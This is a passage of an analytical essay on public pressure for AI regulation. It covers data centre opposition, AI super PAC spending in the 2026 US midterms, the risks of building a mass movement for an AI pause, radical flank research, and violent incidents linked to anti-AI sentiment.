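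A data centre in Pataskala, Ohio, differs from a safety standard in Washington in at least three ways. The data centre's harm is concrete, since people can see the building and its effect on their electricity bills. The people affected live near one another, which removes much of the recruitment problem that PauseAI has. They can also veto the project, either directly at the ballot or through a council whose members they meet in daily life. All three factors are present in the local cases, so we can't tell from them which matters most.

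State-level fights help a little in explaining the difference, because the harm is still concrete but there is no local veto. Legislators proposed statewide moratoriums in 14 states in early 2026. Maine's legislature passed one, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, says communities turned to ballot measures as an alternative. Campaigns over the same worry have succeeded where no single official could block them. Maine is only one state, but its case suggests that the local veto is a large part of the explanation.

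In July, by contrast, New York Governor Kathy Hochul ordered a pause of up to one year on environmental permits for data centres that use 50 megawatts or more, the first statewide moratorium in the country (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order*, 2026). Public anger may explain the order, but so may demand on the grid. According to Linklaters (2026), companies had asked to connect almost 12 gigawatts of data centres by May, and more than 8 of those had joined the queue in 2025 alone. Even Texas, which has a pro-business Republican governor, Greg Abbott, paused new grid connections and ordered an audit.

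#### What the opposition is about

Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) presents the disputes as a proxy for wider anxiety about AI's effect on jobs and daily life. This is probably partly right, as people rarely organise so energetically against ordinary warehouses. But residents' stated complaints are mostly about electricity, water, noise, secrecy and tax breaks. A Texas organiser told Ruddock that rural people resented officials who closed their schools for lack of money while "giving billions to data centers". President Trump has called the opposition a "China PR thing", which experts told PolitiFact was an exaggeration.

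The reason for the opposition matters because it determines what would satisfy people. If a company pays for its own power plant and drops its request for a tax break, many residents would have what they wanted, and the company would still have its computers. The opposition may slow AI by making sites scarcer and more expensive, which people who want a pause can fairly welcome. But it doesn't make models safer, and it gives an advantage to companies that already own large sites. A safety campaigner who joins these residents gains a strong ally in a local dispute, but perhaps not on the next issue.

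### The November 2026 midterms

The congressional election on 3 November 2026 was the first national election with large sums of AI money on both sides. Most of it came through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on an election if they don't coordinate with the candidates.

Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its biggest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent a total of $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, a figure taken from a tracker run by the writer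 Molly White.

Both networks depend largely on money from people who profit from AI, though they disagree about how to regulate it. Public First is not a grassroots organisation, and the amount of money it has doesn't show how concerned the public is.

#### The Bores race

The largest fight was the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, a seat that no Republican could win. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises an Intercept analysis of election filings that gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million. That is 42% of everything the two networks spent in primaries across the country.

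Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on data centres. The industry had spent millions against Bores, but the winner holds much the same views. Leading the Future could still present the result as a warning to other legislators, and some may take it as one. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that supports regulation, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks began and that the backlash lifted him to within a few thousand votes of winning (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026).

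Calvin's account is convenient for his side and leaves out the $15 million that Public First spent to promote Bores, which could explain the rise at least as well. Nearly twice as much money didn't secure a win for the pro-safety candidate. Voters' views on AI regulation can't be inferred from the race, because both leading candidates supported it.

#### November's losses

The industry's committees became more cautious after that. The Intercept found that by late October only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future's largest effort in a competitive race was in South Carolina, where two committees linked to it spent $4.8 million to support the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. She lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either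 AI network lost, according to Fortune's count.

Democrats won almost everywhere in the month of Andrews's victory, taking both chambers of Congress, and voters were angry about prices, corruption and immigration raids. Campaigners may still be right about why Andrews won, but crypto committees also did badly. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake, the crypto industry's main super PAC, lost three of the four competitive general election races it spent on. Nobody had campaigned against those Republicans for supporting crypto servers near voters' homes. If candidates backed by two different industries lost in the same places on the same night, a national swing against Republicans explains most of the losses, perhaps along with some general dislike of technology money.

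White's article also shows how the success rates that such committees advertise can mislead. Fairshake claimed to have backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, about 92%. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Any committee, including a pro-safety one, can raise its success rate by giving small sums to candidates who would win anyway.

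#### Candidates who campaigned on data centres

Data centres came up in many more races than superintelligence did. Levy (2026), in *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand*, wrote in August that opposition to data centres had changed the midterm races and led Trump to defend the industry. In Texas, the new Democratic governor, Gina Hinojosa, had called for a moratorium, and the new senator, James Talarico, wants to end a tax exemption for data centres. The incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have also called for pauses. In Georgia, Democrats won control of the commission that regulates electricity companies, for the first time since 1996.

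In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) credits anger over data centres with helping several Democrats win. But Ruddock, who plainly welcomes the results, says that statewide contests are rarely decided by a single issue, and Data Center Watch had found "limited evidence" that a candidate's position on data centres consistently decides elections. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) says that AI was rarely the main subject of a campaign.

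A proper test would compare Democrats who campaigned against data centres with Democrats in similar districts who didn't, and check whether the first group improved more on their party's previous result. The elections for Georgia's electricity commission come closest to this, because commissioners have few other duties for voters to judge. Even there, people may have voted over their electricity bills and blamed data centres for them, or voted for the party without thinking about either.

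The ballot measures are much better evidence of what voters want than any candidate's victory, because voters decided a single question with no party label attached. Together, the results suggest that many Americans will vote against a data centre in a direct vote. They don't show that Americans will choose a senator based on that issue, and they provide almost no evidence about extinction risk, which was not on any ballot.

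#### What politicians may conclude

The election could change policy even if AI didn't decide any seats, because politicians act on what they believe happened. Smith reports that technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the vote. Investors evidently expected something to change. Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future has just over $20 million left of the roughly $100 million it started with. Its reputation for ending careers, which matters more to it than the money, has also suffered.

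Democratic committee chairs will also gain the power to issue subpoenas in January. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* that Senator Ed Markey has said technology executives will need to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas". Subpoenas don't need the president's signature, so if public pressure produces anything at federal level in 2027, it is more likely to be documents and testimony than a new law.

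### Blocking compared with passing

The table sorts the cases by what supporters of regulation were trying to do.

| Case | Outcome | Best rival to public pressure, or best reason it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| **Trying to pass a measure** | | |
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Governor vetoed it | Industry opposition and Newsom's doubts about the design |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | Became law without audits or a duty of care | A milder bill that the industry could live with |
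| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 | Became law after Hochul weakened it | California had already set the standard |
| Maine data centre moratorium, 2026 | Governor vetoed it | One official could stop it |
| New York data centre pause, 2026 | In force for up to a year | Strain on the power grid |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, 2026 | Not law | Trump's veto, and only three months have passed |
| Binding AI law in Britain | No government bill | Ministers want an international agreement first |
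| Local ballot measures, November 2026 | Data centres lost 40 of 41 | Measures reach the ballot where opponents are strong |
| **Trying to block a measure** | | |
| Moratorium on state AI laws, July 2025 | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 | States' rights, child safety and populist conservatives |
| Preemption in the defence bill, December 2025 | Leaders dropped it | The same coalition |
| Trump's order against state laws, December 2025 | In force, with opponents contesting it | A president needs no vote |
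| Preemption drafts, 2026 | Not law | Congress passes few large bills in an election year |
| Delay of the EU AI Act, 2025 to 2026 | Delay went through | Late technical standards and business lobbying |

Leaving out the local votes, supporters of regulation passed three of the seven measures they wanted and blocked two of the five they opposed, or three if the 2026 drafts count as blocked. These are too few cases to show a difference, so the count doesn't support the common belief that public pressure is better at blocking measures than at passing them.

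It looks more plausible when the quality of the wins is considered. Congress dropped the 2025 moratorium entirely and passed the defence bill without preemption. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both lost the provisions that would have restrained companies most, and New York's pause expires after a year unless renewed. This pattern fits the bias against change in Gilens and Page's data, although that bias helped the industry on SB 1047.

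The local votes fit either heading because residents pass a rule to block a building. They do this at a level of government where very few people can refuse them.

Opponents of preemption also have to block every attempt, even when voters are thinking about something else, because one success in Congress could undo years of work in the states. Supporters have made five attempts in about eighteen months. But blocking preemption and passing state laws depend on each other more than counting them separately would show. If the Senate had kept the moratorium in July 2025, California could not have enforced the law that Newsom signed that September, and Hochul would have had little reason to sign hers.

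## Ways mass advocacy can damage its own cause

In September 2025, two months after the Senate removed the moratorium on state AI laws, the AI policy researcher Anton Leicht urged AI safety organisations not to build a popular movement. He thought a movement would put the field's two political assets at risk: genuine public support for regulation and experts whom officials trusted. He described four ways this could happen, for which the evidence varies considerably.

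### Demands that go out of date

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it, roughly the scale of GPT-4. Very few models had reached that threshold when negotiators settled the text in late 2023, but the research group Epoch AI counted more than 30 by mid-2025, so it now covers many ordinary models as well as the most advanced ones. The threshold also doesn't account for the computing a model does when it answers, which developers have learned to increase to get better results.

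Leicht uses this threshold as an example of a demand that would be unworkable today if a movement had formed around it. Officials can revise a number, but people join a movement for a specific request and may see a new one as betrayal. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could see whether fewer people were dying. Nobody can see whether the risk of extinction is falling, so an AI movement's leaders would struggle to show members why the request had to change. Some apparent victories could also make matters worse. If protests led companies to stop releasing their best models but keep using them internally, the public would see less of the danger.

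PauseAI answers that a movement needs "one clear, defensible demand". Da Rui and Fournes call the pause an instrument and say they would back a better one if it appeared. This reply deals well with the threshold example, because the word "pause" specifies no number and treaty drafters can define it to suit the technology of the time. The reply is less convincing if a pause stops being the best policy. People who had marched for a pause for years might refuse to follow their leaders to a different demand, and PauseAI has not yet had to ask its supporters to switch.

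Leicht's historical example is Brexit. The campaign to leave the EU united people with very different grievances behind one policy, and he points out that UKIP, the party that had pushed for the referendum, did badly afterwards. But its former leader, Nigel Farage, later won back many of the same voters with a new party, Reform UK, which led national polls in 2025 largely on immigration. Movements can evidently change their demands, but Reform UK took its new demand from what angered voters, and an AI movement would need to follow technical advice instead.

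### Takeover by stronger causes

Leicht expects organisers to appeal to fears about jobs, the environment and the power of technology companies, because few people will march over a complicated argument about loss of control. People who join for those reasons could soon outnumber the movement's founders, and he thinks the 2028 presidential campaign will give them plenty of populist ideas to adopt. A politician could then satisfy the movement with a law that ignores the most dangerous systems, since "people want AI regulation" can justify almost any AI law.

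There are already signs of this. About half of PauseAI Australia's recruits care much less about extinction than about other grievances, and a reader of da Rui and Fournes complained that PauseAI's British branch didn't keep its focus on extinction risk. PauseAI has also run a campaign called "AI is not just coming for your job", which uses fear of unemployment to introduce people to the larger subject. In France the campaign led to simultaneous demonstrations in three cities and brought in six partner organisations. The number of demonstrations doesn't show whether the campaign recruits people who come to worry about superintelligence or people who only want to protect their jobs.

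PauseAI's main protection is its federal structure. National chapters adopt a common mission, set of public positions and code of conduct, which they may add to but not contradict. Local groups refer press enquiries upwards. Each chapter uses the PauseAI name under a licence that the global organisation can revoke. The global organisation is also taking control of the web domains and social media accounts that chapters depend on, so a chapter that broke away would lose them.

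This safeguard is largely untested. PauseAI introduced the federation after its leadership changed in December 2025 and had not finished taking over the shared accounts by mid-2026. Its published description of the federation gives no example of a revoked licence. A licence also protects only the name, so it wouldn't stop a populist politician from drawing away most of the marchers.

The structure also doesn't determine what people associate with the name. One AI policy advocate says that PauseAI and PauseAI US both refused requests to oppose Holly Elmore's personal attacks. A PauseAI US employee defended her posts, arguing that people who join AI companies otherwise hear little but praise.

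Industry could also take over a movement. In the same discussion, a critic cited the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created in 1887 to control the railways and which the railways later used to limit competition. A defender of PauseAI replied that this could happen to any regulator, whether a mass movement or a few experts had asked for it. That is fair, but companies may find it easier to mislead thousands of volunteers than a few specialists who read every clause.

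PauseAI chooses language and partners from across the political mainstream to avoid capture by a political party. Its conference at the European Parliament had speakers from four political families, which is modest evidence that the approach works in Europe. Avoiding capture is harder in the United States, where Democrats are already much more likely than Republicans to think AI is moving too fast. The best-known bill to ban superintelligence comes from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, who are both on the left, and a campaign that controls its own wording still can't choose which politicians take up its demand.

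When a coalition negotiates, the demand that matters least to most of its members is the easiest to give up, and in a broad coalition on AI that demand could be preventing extinction. Supporters of such a coalition think people worried about extinction have little to lose. Transformer points out that extinction already comes last among the public's worries about AI, so it may need allies to get into legislation at all. John Sherman, who runs a group that explains AI risk to the public, says the field is "islands" that need to be connected.

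### Real support that looks bought

Astroturfing means presenting an organised or funded campaign as spontaneous public feeling. Leicht argues that even open, sincere organising can be accused of astroturfing, and that the accusation then spreads to people nobody organised. In his account, the moratorium on state laws fell because senators believed the opposition was genuine. If AI safety funders had spent the previous year organising populist conservatives, the moratorium's supporters could have traced the phone calls to those funders and dismissed them. PauseAI campaigned against the moratorium, but Leicht thinks this did no harm only because Steve Bannon's effort was so much larger.

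Some supporters of movement-building have told Leicht that votes count the same whoever organised them. He replies that a politician who hears from 5,000 people treats them as a sample of much wider public opinion rather than as 5,000 votes to win, and that the sample is biased if a funder assembled it.

Politicians can also judge public opinion from polls. Quinnipiac found 86% support for independent safety standards among people whom no AI safety group had recruited. But polls mostly measure opinion, while unprompted calls to politicians also show that people care enough to act. An accusation of astroturfing therefore does the most damage to evidence that people care about the issue, which is the evidence campaigners have least of.

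Nobody can rerun the moratorium vote with a funded movement in place, but later events are a rough substitute. Organised campaigning on AI grew considerably over the next year, much of it with money from Anthropic and other interested donors, and Congress still did not pass preemption. This suggests that visible funding doesn't ruin a cause, but the governors, musicians and child safety groups who did much of the work had their own reputations to rely on.

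The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has dismissed attempts to explain AI risk as "propaganda" paid for by "unaccountable dark money", Transformer reports. This may not persuade many neutral listeners, since he gave $25 million to a pro-AI political network. PauseAI's small budget also makes it an unlikely front group. But its largest single funder is the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 pause letter, according to *Pause AI and Stop AI*, a report for Fortune (Goldman, 2026). Opponents can therefore link a rich organisation to a street protest, and PauseAI's best defence is to disclose the funding before they do.

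### Experts blamed for activists

Most people know little about AI safety, so the first activists they see on the news may shape their view of everyone in the field. Leicht compares this with the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been a major donor to AI safety work, and his fraud hurt the reputation of researchers who had nothing to do with his business. Protests are designed to attract attention, so Leicht expects protesters' mistakes to do more damage.

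Critics do generalise from individual activists to the wider movement. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* treats one man's alleged threats as a reason to examine everybody who warns of extinction. Expert organisations also act as if one person's words could discredit them. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement on extinction, hired Sherman as its director of public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later. Transformer reports that podcast clips had surfaced in which he said people should respond to the AI race by burning down the companies' labs. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI down.

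### What research on radical flanks has found

A movement's most extreme wing can increase support for its moderates by making them look reasonable in comparison, or reduce it by making the whole movement look dangerous. Researchers call this the radical flank effect.

In 2022 the sociologists Brent Simpson and Robb Willer and the psychologist Matthew Feinberg published two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. All participants read the same description of a moderate group. They also read about a second group in the same movement, whose aims and tactics were each described as either moderate or radical. When the second group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, participants supported the moderate group more. They also saw the moderate group as less radical and identified with it more. Radical aims did not have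 the same effect.

A study of real protests found something similar. In November 2022 the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, for several days. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed about 1,400 people before and after the protests. Support for the much more moderate Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil were more likely to have increased their support for Friends of the Earth. The rise is small, and because the study had no control group, other news could explain some of it.

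Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, who worked on that study, gave Transformer the example of Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads to demand better-insulated homes. The public disliked the tactic, and the group said it had failed. Social Change Lab still credits the group with making insulation a much more prominent issue, which helped more moderate groups win policy changes. Rogers also warned that violence can tarnish a whole movement.

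Research from Spain supports that warning. In May 2016, riots broke out in Barcelona over the eviction of squatters while a survey was under way. The political scientists Jordi Muñoz and Eva Anduiza compared people interviewed before the riots with those interviewed after. Support for 15-M, a largely peaceful protest movement that the public associated with the squatters, was about 12 percentage points lower in the second group.

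Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates, but only if people see the two as clearly distinct. This condition could be demanding. Suppose that radicals raise support for moderates by 2.6 points among people who can tell the groups apart, as in the British study, and lower it by 12 points among people who can't, as in the Spanish one. The moderates then gain overall only if more than about 82% of people can tell them apart. The two studies looked at very different tactics, road blocks and riots, so the true figure could be far from 82%, but moderates can lose a lot of support if people confuse them with violent groups.

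Friends of the Earth had existed for half a century when Just Stop Oil appeared. PauseAI and Stop AI are both new and have similar names, and Stop AI's two founders came from PauseAI. Elmore told Goldman that she had "kicked them out" because they wanted to break the law. Experts and activists also overlap. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at the March 2026 protest in San Francisco. On present evidence, Leicht is right that AI safety doesn't meet his condition.

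### The threat of November 2025

On 21 November 2025 OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay inside their offices. Callers had told police that a 27-year-old co-founder of Stop AI was threatening to go to several of the company's offices and "murder people", Goldman reports. He had allegedly assaulted one of Stop AI's leaders during an argument in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. That morning he had posted online that he was no longer part of the group.

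No attack followed. The man disappeared and was still missing in April 2026. *Some key events described in the Atlantic article*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the magazine's conclusion that his true intentions are "impossible to know at this point". Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence, and Stop AI later said it had removed both of its founders during 2025.

### The attacks of 2026

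At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco and set fire to an outer gate. Less than an hour later, a man struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old from Texas, and prosecutors say he committed both acts and had come to kill Altman. According to the Associated Press's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026), he was carrying a document that discussed "our impending extinction" and threatened Altman.

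He faces federal charges and state charges that include attempted murder. Newsday reports that he pleaded not guilty in May. His lawyer called the case "a property crime at best" (Bloomberg Government, *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*, 2026). In June police were still investigating whether he had help (Maxwell, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, 2026). In July his lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis, and a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026).

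The suspect had joined PauseAI's public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. PauseAI said none explicitly called for violence, that it had flagged one as ambiguous, and that he never had a role in the group. He had also joined Stop AI's forum and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Stop AI says it answered with a firm yes and he then stopped posting.

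There is weaker evidence that hostility to AI also motivated two shootings that month. Two days after the petrol bomb, someone fired a gun at Altman's home. Police arrested two people and released them while they investigated, and Transformer reports that the pair had no known connection to the first suspect. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels*, notes that the authorities attributed only the first attack to hatred of AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that shots hit the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor, a few days before the petrol bomb. He had just backed an unpopular data centre, and the timing suggests a motive but doesn't prove one.

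Disputes over data centres have continued to produce threats. *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes threats against officials and arrests of residents at public meetings. These arrests are far less serious than a petrol bomb, and most of the residents have no link to AI safety.

### Whether warnings lead to violence

Campaign groups immediately condemned the attack on Altman's home. Anthony Aguirre, the head of the Future of Life Institute, said violence and intimidation had no place in the debate. Nathan Calvin of Encode called the attack "beyond disturbing and awful" in a post quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*. But many people online joked about the attack or cheered it, and Transformer found that much of the approval came from outside the AI safety community.

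Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has followed PauseAI and Stop AI for years, blames apocalyptic messaging, which she told Goldman can radicalise young, anxious people even when nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, distinguishes groups that want regulation or a pause from people who want to destroy technology, and thinks it would be wrong to blame attacks on the mere existence of the former. He points to the Luddites, English textile workers of the early nineteenth century, who turned to violence after their complaints were ignored.

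A warning that reaches tens of millions of people will also reach a few who are unstable or already inclined to violence, and one of them can do a great deal of harm. Such violence is rare. In Politico's September poll, 17% of American adults, or about 45 million people, were "almost certain" that AI could wipe everyone out, and if even a small fraction of them had turned violent because of that belief, there would have been many more attacks. Campaigners can't eliminate the risk without keeping quiet about a danger they believe is real, but they can avoid language about burning laboratories and refuse to describe individual executives as murderers.

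Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, argues that nonviolent campaigns give frightened people an alternative to violence. This is plausible, and decades of dire climate warnings have led to few attacks on oil executives. But the San Francisco case doesn't support her argument, because the suspect found two groups that offered peaceful work and allegedly chose violence anyway. If he was psychotic at the time, his case is weak evidence of how ordinary supporters respond to a frightening message or a chance to volunteer.

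PauseAI followed its rule against allying with violent people when that rule was tested. Da Rui and Fournes describe an association with violence as reversible if the movement acts fast and "catastrophic if not". PauseAI acted fast but was still associated with the attack. Elmore was travelling to Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with Congress when it happened, and landed to questions about a man she had never worked with. A ban on violence can stop a group from endorsing an attacker, but the group can still be linked to one because anyone can join its public chat server.

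No pollster seems to have measured opinion of AI safety groups before and after the attack. The nearest evidence is Quinnipiac's question about AI's effect on people's daily lives. The results barely changed between March and September, so concern about AI survived the attack. Tens of thousands of people also signed up to PauseAI's British campaign five months later, so the name could still attract supporters. But this evidence covers only the general public and sympathisers. Leicht predicts damage among officials, who might quietly stop inviting an expert to meetings, and surveys would not easily detect that.

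After the attack, Altman asked everyone to calm their rhetoric, but he also wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified".

### Narrow groups or a broad movement

Leicht doesn't want the public to stay silent, but he would replace the single movement with many narrow organisations, each speaking for one constituency about its own concern: unions about work, artists about copyright, young people about abuse. If one organisation behaved badly, the public would not automatically blame AI safety researchers. His favourite example is Encode, a youth organisation that campaigned for laws against AI-made sexual images of children.

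Encode's history partly supports him. Sneha Revanur founded it as a teenager in 2020 to oppose a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with risk-scoring algorithms. Four years later it co-sponsored SB 1047, a bill about catastrophic risk. A small organisation with a clear constituency completely changed what it was asking for and survived. But by then Encode was working on the same subject as the AI safety groups and was no longer very narrow.

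Encode is a youth group with a record of its own, but that did not protect it from accusations about money. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed Encode, asking about its funding, as part of the company's legal fight with Elon Musk. OpenAI suspected that Musk was behind some of its critics, and Encode denied that he was behind it. The case suggests that staying narrow is at best a partial defence against accusations of astroturfing.

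The larger weakness is that opponents can satisfy narrow groups one at a time. Marsha Blackburn's short-lived deal on the moratorium might have held if it had been better drafted, and it would then have protected children and musicians but not state laws on catastrophic risk. An artists' union that wins on copyright has no obligation to keep fighting for limits on superintelligence, and its members might reasonably object if it did.

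That is the best argument for a group whose main demand is a pause. Da Rui and Fournes also dispute Leicht's assumption about what happens if nobody builds a movement. They argue that public anger is rising anyway, and that if people have no peaceful organisation to join, it will find "more diffuse or more hostile outlets". The spread of data centre protests, which began without much help from AI safety funders, makes this argument more convincing now than it was in September 2025.

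PauseAI has shown that it can recruit volunteers cheaply and respond responsibly to an attack, but not that it can grow a hundredfold and keep its purpose, or that a broad movement can win a pause. Leicht and PauseAI also want different things. Leicht expects useful policy to come as a series of changing, technical measures, such as transparency rules and whistleblower protection, and a few narrow groups working with experts can probably win many of those. PauseAI wants to stop the most advanced AI research, which would burden companies and governments far more, and no narrow group has a reason to make that its priority. Advocates can get most of what they want on audits and incident reports without the risks Leicht describes, but they have to accept some of those risks if they think a pause is necessary.
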